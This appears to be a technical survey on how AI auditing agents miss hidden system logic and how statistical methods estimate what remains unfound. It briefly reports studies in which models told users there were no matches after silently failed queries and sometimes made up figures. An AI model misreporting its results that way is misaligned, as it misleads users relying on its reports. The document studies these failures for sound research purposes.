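Agents lose more information when they summarize repeatedly. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on chains of handoffs, and all six lost information. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record eliminated that part of the loss.

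A single agent can lose its own findings in the same way. *CocoaBench* (2026) describes an agent comparing drug trials across 47 papers. Its harness silently dropped early results to make room for new ones. The agent noticed that results were missing but didn't know why. It kept fetching the same data and had not finished when the run stopped at turn 71.

### Evidence that disappears

Some evidence exists only for a moment. A database lock, for example, stops two programs from changing the same record at once, and it disappears when the first program finishes. An agent that asks for current locks a minute later gets an empty list, which is accurate for that moment but doesn't show whether a lock existed earlier.

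*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) studies this problem at a large technology company, where Claude Code diagnosed eight database incidents over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages. The agent could read the whole repository but had little access to the live system. A person had to run its database queries, and it could not open some of the logs.

Pinto used session transcripts and code changes to identify false starts, meaning explanations or fixes that the agent later withdrew or that a later change corrected. He coded an incident as "access" if the evidence against a false start was out of the agent's reach, "reasoning" if the agent had ignored or misread that evidence, and "mixed" if both applied. He coded incidents without a wrong explanation as "sufficient".

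| Incident | Access the agent lacked | Reasoning error | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server ran out of memory | None | None | Sufficient |
| Summary step blocked by its own lock | Live view of locks | None | Access |
| Lock not released | Live view of locks | First guess contradicted the code | Mixed |
| Messages queued too early | None | None | Sufficient |
| Campaign vanished from a screen | None | None | Sufficient |
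| Slow sending | Live speed measurements | Overlooked a limit in the settings | Mixed |
| Records deleted during an update | Clear label for test or live system | Fixed on an old problem | Mixed |
| Faulty retry after a deadlock | Full deadlock report | Misread how undoing a transaction works | Mixed |

All five incidents that depended on several processes running at once began with a false start and involved an access gap. In the slow-sending case, the agent went through six wrong explanations. The relevant limit was in the repository, but only live measurements would have shown that the system was hitting it.

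A deadlock occurs when two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. The company's application log cut off the part of the error that named the transactions involved. The agent saw that the text was truncated, but the full report was in a server log that it could not read.

Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did, but only narrowly, with access gaps in five incidents and reasoning errors in four. Another coder might also count confusing the test system with the live one as a reasoning error, which would tie the two at four each. Pinto directed the agent during the incidents and coded them alone. The study covers one system, and a cheaper open-weight model handled about 79 percent of the model calls, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors. The evidence does show that reading all the source code was not enough for these failures.

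### A detector with a declared boundary

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents Agent Detector, an inventory tool that deals openly with several of these losses. It is an ordinary Windows program that looks for AI agents employees run without their company's approval. It is designed to scan each laptop every hour, checking installed software, settings, running programs and network connections. One sign of an agent is a program that both connects to an AI service and runs commands on the machine.

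Canale and Soulis state that the detector cannot see agents that run wholly in a provider's cloud, because they leave no trace on the laptop. It also cannot see inside virtual machines or WSL, the Linux environment within Windows. From these stated limits, a company that wants those agents in its inventory knows it needs another tool.

The detector was tested on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, and each test was repeated five times. It found all 12 agents in most runs, though two of them in only three of the five, and it flagged none of the harmless programs. Two simpler rules that ignored which service a program contacted found 9 and 10 of the agents, and each wrongly flagged 4 harmless programs.

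Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these results overstate how well the detector works. They had corrected it after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and they ran each scan seconds after an agent started. For many AI services, the detector relies on Windows' temporary record of recently contacted addresses, whose entries expired within one to five minutes. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps a single connection to one of these services open. When Canale and Soulis ran scans at 40 random moments on an agent that connected only intermittently, they detected it 15 times. They never detected an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan.

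Each report lists known gaps, such as missing administrator rights, so that readers do not mistake an empty result for a clean machine. An earlier version of the detector missed agents using several large AI services because it looked up address records in the wrong form, but its reports attributed the gap to missing administrator rights. Canale and Soulis first thought so too, but when they ran the detector as administrator, it missed the same agents.

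## Signs that part of a system is out of view

When a search finds nothing, the auditing agent has to decide whether to report that the item does not exist or that the agent does not know whether it exists. Database researchers worked out the consequences of both policies in the 1970s.

### Closed-world and open-world answers

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the two policies. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any fact it cannot prove from the database as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a fact stays unknown unless the system can prove it false. Reiter's example is an airline database with no entry connecting Vancouver and Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103. A closed-world system answers that the flight does not connect the two cities, while an open-world system treats the connection as unknown.

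In symbols, closed-world reasoning starts from a database DB and works with the larger set

DB ∪ { not P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

where P is a relation, such as "connects", and c is a list of named things, such as a flight and two cities. The convention saves a lot of storage, because an airline's flights leave far more pairs of cities unconnected than connected. But it presumes complete knowledge of the subject. As Reiter puts it, "There are no gaps in our knowledge." An airline can meet that condition for its own flights because it schedules them.

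Closed-world reasoning treats a statement as false if it can't be proved, which can mislead an agent that sees only part of a system. Suppose a billing agent has read all 400 of a utility's programs and knows from a staff manual that the utility keeps a hardship register. None of the programs connects the register with the late fee, so the agent concludes by closed-world reasoning that the register does not affect the fee. This is false, because a database trigger cancels the fee for everyone on the register, and the agent's file reader cannot show triggers.

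The closed-world assumption can also contradict what the agent already knows. Reiter's example is a database containing only "P(a) or P(b)". Neither half can be proved from it, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry. An audit can easily produce entries like this. If the agent knows that either the tariff library or a stored procedure rounds the charge, but not which, the assumption would lead it to conclude that neither does. Reiter proved that this problem cannot arise in a consistent database of plain facts and simple if-then rules, but partial findings often do not take that form.

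The open-world assumption avoids these errors but is not very useful by itself. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, point out that under this assumption a database that stores only positive facts can never answer "no". Such a system can only answer "unknown" when asked whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen. A utility planning a replacement system needs some firm negatives, such as "no other trigger changes the late fee".

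### Local closed world information

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a softbot, or software robot, built at the University of Washington in the early 1990s. A user stated a goal, and the softbot planned and ran the UNIX commands to achieve it. When asked to send memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University), the softbot could not assume that the one Mitchell in its records was the only one at the university. But it could run a command that listed every Mitchell there, and then record that its list was complete.

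*Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a middle position in which the agent treats the world as open except where it has recorded that its information is complete. The agent has local closed world information, or LCW, for a formula when it knows whether each possible instance of the formula is true or false. For the formula "f is a file in the directory /tex", each instance replaces f with a possible file name.

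Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, explain how a directory listing provides this. The UNIX command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. Suppose it returns `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`. The agent stores those two facts in one database. It can't store the endless list of files that are not in /tex, so it adds a single statement to a second database:

LCW(f is in /tex)

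To answer a question about a file, the agent looks for the fact in the first database. If the fact is not there, the agent checks whether an LCW statement covers it. If one does, the answer is "false", and if none does, the answer is "unknown". After listing /tex, the agent can say that `foo` is not there, but not whether `foo` is in another directory.

A billing agent with a full list of the triggers on the `charges` table could rule out any other trigger on that table. The list would not cover triggers on the `bills` table or scheduled jobs.

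Later events can destroy local closed-world information (LCW). If the agent knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it loses LCW for the lengths because it no longer knows that file's length. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same effect until the agent measures it. Moving a file out preserves LCW because the agent still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

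The softbot could track these losses when its own actions caused them. Golden and colleagues assumed that nothing else changed the files without the softbot noticing, although the softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times. An audit of a live system needs a similar limit on how long it relies on its findings, because a list of triggers made on Monday may be out of date by Friday if an administrator can add one on Wednesday.

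Golden and colleagues tested the method on two sets of file-handling problems, with and without LCW.

| Problem set | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

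Without LCW, the softbot kept looking in places it had already searched, and it hit the time limit on nine of the 36 problems. With LCW, it finished them all, and it could give up quickly on an impossible goal because it could detect when further searching was pointless. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) reports later experiments in which LCW cut the number of actions by a factor of one hundred and the method made over 99 percent of the desired inferences. These experiments show that LCW saves work, but they don't test what happens when a command returns less than its description specifies, which is the main risk in an audit.

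LCW also has trouble with exceptions. Babaian and Schmolze (2000) note in *PSIPLAN* that if even one instance becomes unknown, the agent must discard the whole LCW statement. Their alternative attaches a list of exceptions, as in "there are no PostScript files in /tex except `a.ps` and possibly `fig`". This suits audits because an agent can often read all but a few items. The billing agent could write that no trigger changes the late fee except `waive_late_fee` and possibly one other, whose text it could not read.

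Modern agents rarely keep such databases, but a prompt can state which records are complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models respect such statements. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but does not mention approval. The correct answer to whether it may go live is "unknown" if the record is open, and "no" if the prompt says that the list of services that may go live is complete. Each scenario came in an open, a closed and a locally closed version. The right answer depended on the version in 192 scenarios, and the six models got all three versions right in 18 to 99 percent of these, depending on the model.

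Local closure was the hardest. Three of the models always correctly answered "unknown" when the relevant list was open. When the list was complete and the answer should have been "no", they were right only 50 to 62 percent of the time, because they often answered "unknown". Some models also made the more dangerous mistake of treating absence from a partial source as proof of absence. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in 30 percent of the relevant cases when the evidence came from one complete source and one partial source.

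Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect, so the task is possible for a language model. The test included no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and its scenarios came from templates and involved no real tools. The models were also told which lists were complete, which an auditing agent usually has to find out for itself.

### Tools that return less than expected

An agent can safely record local closed-world (LCW) information only if it has good reason to believe that its tool returns everything. The softbot's designers used `ls -a` because plain `ls` leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. If they had described plain `ls` as a complete listing, the softbot would have reasoned correctly from that description to the false conclusion that those files did not exist.

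An agent can sometimes avoid mistaking partial results for complete ones by reading the tool's documentation. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes office agents whose search tools return at most five results, as the tools' descriptions state. When a search returned five calendar events, the model assumed there were no more. With that limit, only a search that returns fewer than five results can support a claim that the list is complete.

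Other tools give no sign that part of the system is out of view. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four queries to a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. All four returned a normal success code.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
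| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

The service uses the code `vp`, so a search for `vice_president` returns no records. The size range also needs a comma. With a hyphen, the service ignores the range and returns as many records as a query with no range. An agent that sees only the second row could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks and let them query live services. In 94 runs, the final result was empty because of how the query was worded. In 41 percent of these runs, the model told the user that there were no matches, though sometimes with a caution. In another 12 percent, it made up a figure. The models tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts worked. They tried synonyms such as "security" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it". Li and colleagues disclose a competing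 interest, as they are affiliated with the company whose gateway carried the queries.

Agents also seem to need an obvious signal before they suspect a tool. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3 percent of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8 percent of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Agents also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8 percent may have been lucky guesses. Instructing the agents to check after every call did not close the gap.

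A better instruction would list specific things to check. Missing logic often leaves traces in parts of the system that the agent can see. The rest of this section describes five such traces.

### References that lead nowhere

A dangling reference is a name that appears in the inspected material without a definition. To find dangling references, the agent lists every program, procedure, table and setting that the code mentions, then crosses off those it can trace to a definition.

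In the billing system, the names left over include `TARIFLIB`, the compiled tariff library, and `apply_adjustments`, a stored procedure. Such names are probably the most useful sign, because the agent can use them to work out what to ask for. The code around each call also gives some idea of what the missing part does.

Data can contain dangling references too. Suppose one of the charge codes in the `charges` table is `REBATE`, but none of the 300 listed rules creates a rebate. Something outside the list probably does, or used to.

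A similar but weaker clue is a gap in a pattern. Razniewski and colleagues mention that most Nobel Prize winners in a knowledge base have a university degree, so an entry for a winner with no university is likely to be incomplete. If the inventory has a winter price for every tariff band but one, the agent should look for the missing price, though that band may not have one.

Some dangling references are false alarms. A name may belong to a standard routine that comes with the programming language, or to a program that the utility deleted years ago along with the only feature that used it. The agent should still count the references it cannot resolve. When Li and colleagues analyzed 2,501 published descriptions of web services, they counted the unresolved references rather than guess what the missing definitions contained.

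The method cannot find logic that the visible code never names, such as the trigger `waive_late_fee`. When a call takes its target from a variable, the agent can see that something is missing but has no name to look up.

### Data that changes without a listed rule

If a value in the database changes and no listed rule could have changed it, something else did. An agent can check for this by comparing two copies of the database taken at different times.

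Suppose 212 accounts with balances under two dollars drop to zero between two nightly copies. The customers made no payments, and none of the 300 rules clears a balance without one. The cause is WRITEOFF, a scheduled job that the agent missed when its tool returned only 100 of the 137 jobs. The agent doesn't know that yet, but the small balances and the time of the change suggest an automatic process that runs at night, which is a good reason to ask the scheduler again, this time for the second page of jobs.

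An unexplained change shows that something the agent had not accounted for wrote to the database, so any earlier listing the agent was treating as complete may be incomplete. The change does not prove that a rule exists, because a clerk may have corrected the accounts by hand, or another company's system may have sent new data.

The comparison can miss hidden logic in several ways. It cannot reveal a job that did not run between the two copies, such as a year-end job, or changes that were reversed before the second copy was made. If a listed rule and another program write to the same column, the agent may attribute the program's changes to the rule. The comparison also misses the hardship trigger, which sets the late fee to zero before the database stores the charge, so the agent sees a new charge of zero and no later change. To detect the trigger, the agent would have to compare the amount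 the program sent with the amount the database stored.

The agent can make one change on a test copy and then list everything else that changed. This is better than asking it to predict the effects. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested leading models in a copy of a business system with more than 4,000 rules and 55 active workflows, many of them invisible to the agent. The models consistently failed to predict how one change would spread to other tables, and they broke rules without noticing.

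### Outputs that the listed rules do not predict

When issued bills differ from the amounts the 300 rules predict, the pattern of the differences can help the agent work out what is missing.

Suppose the agent calculates 1,000 past bills from its rules and gets 961 right. For 31 of the other 39 bills, the rules predict a late fee that the customer did not pay, and all 31 customers are on the hardship register. For six more, the rules predict a few cents or a few dollars, but the bill is exactly 5.00. The last two have no obvious explanation.

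The 31 bills suggest that the utility waives late fees for customers on the register, but they don't show where that rule is. The six bills suggest that `MIN_BILL_AMOUNT`, a setting the agent knew only by name, was 5.00 when the utility issued them. The agent should list the last two bills as unexplained rather than invent a rule to fit them.

A pattern like this can mislead. If all 31 customers also receive paper bills, the exemption could depend on that instead, and the agent would need a customer with only one of the two characteristics to tell which one matters. Some mismatches arise because settings have changed since the bill was issued. A bill from last March may be correct under last March's prices. Two missing rules can also cancel out. If the inventory lacks a surcharge and a discount of equal size, the bill will still match.

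Past bills cover only situations that have already occurred, but an agent that can run the system can choose its own test cases. Engineers compare a rebuilt program with the original in the same way.

### Sources that disagree

An agent can look for missing items by comparing two lists of the same thing. For example, the utility's scheduler holds 137 jobs, and the server logs every program it starts. Suppose the past year's log contains 134 of the scheduled jobs and two other programs that start every night. The two extra programs probably belong to a second scheduler that nobody mentioned. The three jobs missing from the log may be inactive or may run on another server.

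A stated total can be enough to suggest that something is missing. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a text that puts the number of Nobel laureates in physics at 218. Anyone can compare that figure with the number of laureates in a knowledge base, without a second list of names. If an old operations manual gives a total of 140 nightly jobs and the agent sees only 137, it should find out what happened to the other three, though the manual may be out of date.

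If the repository has a script for a trigger that the live database does not list, the trigger may no longer exist, or the agent's account may lack permission to see it. The disagreement alone does not show which source is right. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes conflicts of this kind. To pass, an agent must tell the user that the sources disagree instead of quietly picking one.

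Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent. Documentation generated from the utility's source code will match the code, and both will omit the hardship trigger. Even independent sources can miss the same item. A job that runs once every five years could be absent from both a year's log and a manual that covers only regular work. With further assumptions, an auditor can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items both missed.

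### Planted test items

The most direct way to test a tool is to check whether it finds something known to exist. An administrator could add a harmless trigger called `audit_probe` to a test copy of the `charges` table and ask the agent to list the table's triggers. If the list comes back empty, the agent's account probably lacks permission to see triggers, and its earlier empty lists are not evidence that there were none. In a live billing system, it would be safer to test with an existing item that the administrator knows about.

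Li and colleagues used a similar check to test web services. They made three types of query:

- the basic query, without the filter they wanted to test
- the same query with a filter value known to be valid
- the same query with a variant of that value, such as a synonym or a different format

If a query with a valid filter value returns records and the same query with a variant of that value returns none, the service probably did not recognize the variant. If the variant returns exactly what the basic query returned without the filter, the service did not apply the filter. The basic query was run twice to check that the data was not changing in the meantime.

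The results depended on how the service described its accepted values. If the description was in a form software could check, an invalid value produced an error in all 111 cases. If it was only in text for human readers, the query failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. A billing agent could check its trigger list the same way by looking up a table with a known trigger before looking up `charges`.

Li and colleagues themselves found a case that the check misses. One service's description listed only "used" and "new" as values for a car's condition, although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models requested used ones in all 23 attempts. The service returned 21 plausible records, and the three-query comparison did not reveal that the models had requested the wrong condition.

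The agent also has to look for the planted item, because the length of a list may not show that something is missing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) deleted the answers to certain questions from a search index. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, with other text in place of the deleted answers.

Planted items test only the kinds of gap that somebody thought of. A search for `late_fee` will find a planted rule named `late_fee_test`, but that does not show whether it would find a rule that calls the fee `penalty`. Finding a test trigger on `charges` does not show whether the agent can find triggers on `bills`, or anything in a second database that it has never connected to. A test copy may also have different permissions from the live system, so the agent could find the planted trigger in the copy and still miss the real one in the live system.

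## Estimating how much has not been found

An unresolved name or an unexplained bill shows an auditing agent that its list is incomplete, but not by how much. Statisticians have methods for estimating how many items remain unfound, and several of these methods came from biologists counting animals. Most rely on how often the same item turns up more than once. If almost everything an agent finds is already on its list, probably little remains to be found.

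### Capture-recapture

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 80 percent of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 80 percent of the lake's fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the utility wants to find every rule that applies only to business customers. One agent follows calls from the program that prepares business bills and finds 60 rules. A second agent searches the code for the fields that hold amounts and finds 50. The lists share 40 rules, so together they contain 70 distinct ones. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, so about five rules are on neither list.

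The estimate is rough because the lists are short. Douglas Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. It gives 74.9 here, with a 95 percent interval from about 69 to 81. Since the agents have already found 70 rules, the number missing could be from zero to about 11.

The method assumes that the set of rules does not change between the two searches and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same rule. If the agents word five of the shared rules so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 35 and the estimate rises to 86. Wrong entries also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which one list is complete and correct. The estimate is then the true number of rules divided by the other list's precision, so if a fifth of that list is wrong,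 the estimate is 25 percent too high.

More often, the estimate is too low because some rules are easier than others for every agent to find. The formula assumes that a rule on one list is no more likely than any other rule to be on the second. Suppose there are 100 rules, of which 50 have clear names and are in well-organized programs, while the other 50 are hidden in form events. Two agents each find 90 percent of the easy rules and 10 percent of the hard ones. On average, each agent lists 50 rules and the lists share 41, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 41 = 61. Together they have found 59, so a reader would conclude that about two rules are missing, when the real number is 41.

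Agents that divide up the work can cause the opposite error. If one mostly reads programs and the other mostly reads triggers, they will find few of the same rules and the estimate will be too high.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers began using the method in 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting known defects in a program before testing it. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 40 real ones, the formula gives 40 × 20 / 16 = 50 real defects in total. An administrator could do the same by planting billing rules. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) mentions the usual objection, that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. If so, the testers look more thorough than they are, and the estimate is too low.

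Starting in 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues treated each reviewer of a design document as a separate catch. They applied the method to 13 review sessions. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the best available check was to ask the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and they thought so.

Briand and colleagues had a better test, because they knew the true number of defects. In earlier experiments at a NASA center, six to eight professionals had separately searched each of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues used these records to simulate thousands of inspections with different numbers of inspectors, and compared the results of six estimators with the true number of defects.

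Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a typical error of at most 20 percent and no extreme results. The jackknife, one of the better estimators, allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors it was still typically 27 percent too low. Estimators devised by the statistician Anne Chao came closer on average but were occasionally far too high. The highest estimate with three inspectors was 15 times the true number.

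Other studies broadly agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also got estimates that were too low, and improved them with a correction based on experience. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field lacked experience of using it in practice. *Estimating the number of components with defects* (Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues), a case study of decisions about when to release software, was more favorable, finding that capture-recapture and two other approaches worked "quite well".

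Two agents are too few for a reliable estimate by Briand and colleagues' standard. A result of 75 is still a useful sign that rules are missing, but it is weak evidence that only five are missing.

### Rules seen once or twice

If an agent can record which rule fires each time the system calculates a bill, it can make an estimate from a single record. Suppose it logs 1,000 firings, and 12 of the rules in the log fired exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next firing will show a new rule is

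f₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2 percent

where f₁ is the number of rules seen once and n is the number of firings. To see why, remove one firing from the log at random. There is a 1.2 percent chance that it belongs to one of those 12 rules, and in that case the remaining 999 firings contain no trace of the rule. The next firing after the log ends is in nearly the same position as the one removed.

The 1.2 percent is a share of firings, not of rules, so it could come from one missing rule or from a hundred very rare ones. The estimate can also vary a lot from sample to sample, according to *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems language models know.

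Another formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen rules as f₁² / (2·f₂), where f₁ is the number of rules seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If 12 rules were seen once and six were seen twice, the estimate is 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen rules.

The formula comes from a simple case in which all S rules fire equally often, λ times on average. The expected number of rules that never fire is then S·e^(−λ), the expected number that fire once is S·λ·e^(−λ), and the expected number that fire twice is S·(λ²/2)·e^(−λ). Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In a real billing system, some rules fire far less often than others, so the number of unseen rules is usually higher than the formula's estimate. Chao1 is therefore best treated as a minimum.

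*Apodex Discovery* (2026) asked an AI agent to estimate how many useful documents several sources held, using capture-recapture. The agent named the method but scaled up a small sample instead, and gave a figure of 100 for one source. Among the 391 distinct documents from that source, 336 had appeared once and 51 twice, so the Chao1 estimate is 391 + 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,498.

Both formulas require a random sample of what the system does. A year-end rule cannot appear in a log from one night in May, so it does not affect f₁ or f₂.

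### Estimates in fuzz testing

The largest tests of these formulas on software come from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on millions of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through the program as a species and each input as an animal caught. In one example, a fuzzer tested the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week.

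| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

The last column can be checked against results from the rest of the week. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. At 24 hours it had found about 150 more, and the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. The second estimate implied that the fuzzer had found 98 percent of the paths at 24 hours, but it had found at most 95 percent.

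In a larger trial on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. However, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that no tool can work out in general how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach, so researchers have no true figure to test estimates against. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) proposed generating artificial programs for which this figure is known in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*.

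*Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators can be inaccurate and unstable, and often overestimate what a fuzzer can reach. One reason is that modern fuzzers use what they have already found to choose their next inputs, so the inputs are not a random sample. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), by the same group, describes this feedback as an obstacle to any accurate estimate.

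Similarly, an auditing agent that finds one late-fee rule will probably search the neighboring files for more. This is a sensible way to find rules, but it produces poor data for these formulas, so the agent would need a separate random sample to make an estimate.

### Sampling what the agent set aside

Lawyers who must hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit often use software to pick out the likely ones and leave the rest unread. They can check for missed documents by sampling the unread ones. The share of unread documents that are relevant is called elusion.

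Suppose the billing agent sets aside 50,000 passages of code as irrelevant to bills. A reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds no rules. If a share p of the pile contained rules, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The reviewer can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the pile contains a rule.

One percent of 50,000 is 500 passages. If the agent has listed 300 rules and each of those 500 passages contains a different one that it missed, recall could be as low as 300 out of 800, or 38 percent. To rule out five or more missed passages with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to read about 22,500 passages, nearly half the total. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every rule. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, the upper limit doubles to 2 percent.

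Legal reviewers have made a similar mistake about what a sample can show. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within 2 percentage points. If 50,000 documents were discarded, that margin is 1,000 documents.

Repeated checks can also make a review stop too early. Many reviews stop the first time a sample reaches the recall target, a rule that *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls the point estimate threshold. Suppose true recall is 80 percent, the target is 90 percent, and each check uses 20 relevant items. A single check has a 21 percent chance of reaching the target by luck. Across ten independent checks, the chance that at least one reaches it is 90 percent.

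*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tested a more cautious rule, which stops the review only when recall is high enough even at the pessimistic end of the interval around Chao's estimate. In simulations, this rule matched the recall of earlier methods with less reading.

### Two agents with the same model

The easiest way to get a second list is to run the same agent again. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran several Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript programs, looking for security flaws. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a security scanner, and used that scanner's 44 findings as the reference list.

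Claude Opus 4.6, on its medium setting, matched the same 25 findings in all five runs. Capture-recapture on any two of those runs estimates a total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25 findings, which would mean Opus missed nothing. The reference list has 44. Some of the other 19 may not be real flaws, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 36 of the 44 with the same tools, so Opus missed at least 11 that another model found.

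False alarms can also inflate a Chao1 estimate. On the medium setting, Sonnet made 60 reports that matched nothing on the reference list, and 37 of them appeared in only one run. Some may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but a false alarm that appears once raises f₁ just as much as a real flaw does, and a higher f₁ raises the estimate of how many flaws remain unfound.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake, which also works for missed rules. If two agents miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the rules, the share that both miss is

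p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies this to a system with 100 rules and two agents that each find 70.

| Correlation between misses | Rules both miss | Rules both find | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.26 | 14 | 54 | 90 |
| 0.36 | 17 | 57 | 87 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

As the correlation rises, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, so similar agents make an inventory look more complete than it is. The two middle values are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when models judged false statements, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairs from the same model family averaged 0.36, and pairs from different families averaged 0.26. Correlations in a real audit may differ, but these figures suggest that using agents from different families removes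 only part of the bias.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. This was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore miss fewer rules but share a larger proportion of their misses.

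Different models that use the same tool can also miss the same things. If two agents rely on the job list that stops at 100 rows, both will miss the same 37 jobs, even if different companies made their models.

### Rules that neither agent can reach

Suppose the compiled tariff library contains 20 more business rules. Neither agent can read the library, so the lists still have 60 and 50 rules, with 40 in common. The estimate is still 75, but the true total is 95, and the estimate would be the same if the library contained 200 rules.

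Rules that neither agent can find do not affect n₁, n₂ or m, the only inputs to the formula. The agents have found 70 of 95 rules, or 74 percent, but the estimated total of 75 makes it appear that they have found 93 percent. The interval of 69 to 81 also excludes the true total. If the agents kept searching with the same tools, the interval would narrow around 75.

The other methods have the same limit. If the log of rule firings comes from the source programs, the library's rules never appear in it, so Good-Turing and Chao1 do not count them. A reviewer who samples the discarded passages cannot find those rules either, because none of the passages came from the library. Böhme notes that the estimates for a fuzzer apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

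*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on a related problem, counting what AI agents did when every log is incomplete. In one study, an agent had a tool that could run a script of many operations in a single call, and the logs recorded each call as one entry. The agent took 86 percent of its 1,283 actions through this tool. Theodoro then deleted some log entries at random and calculated a 95 percent interval for the true number of actions. The interval contained the true number in 76 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the agent had no such tool, and nothing in the estimates indicated the problem.

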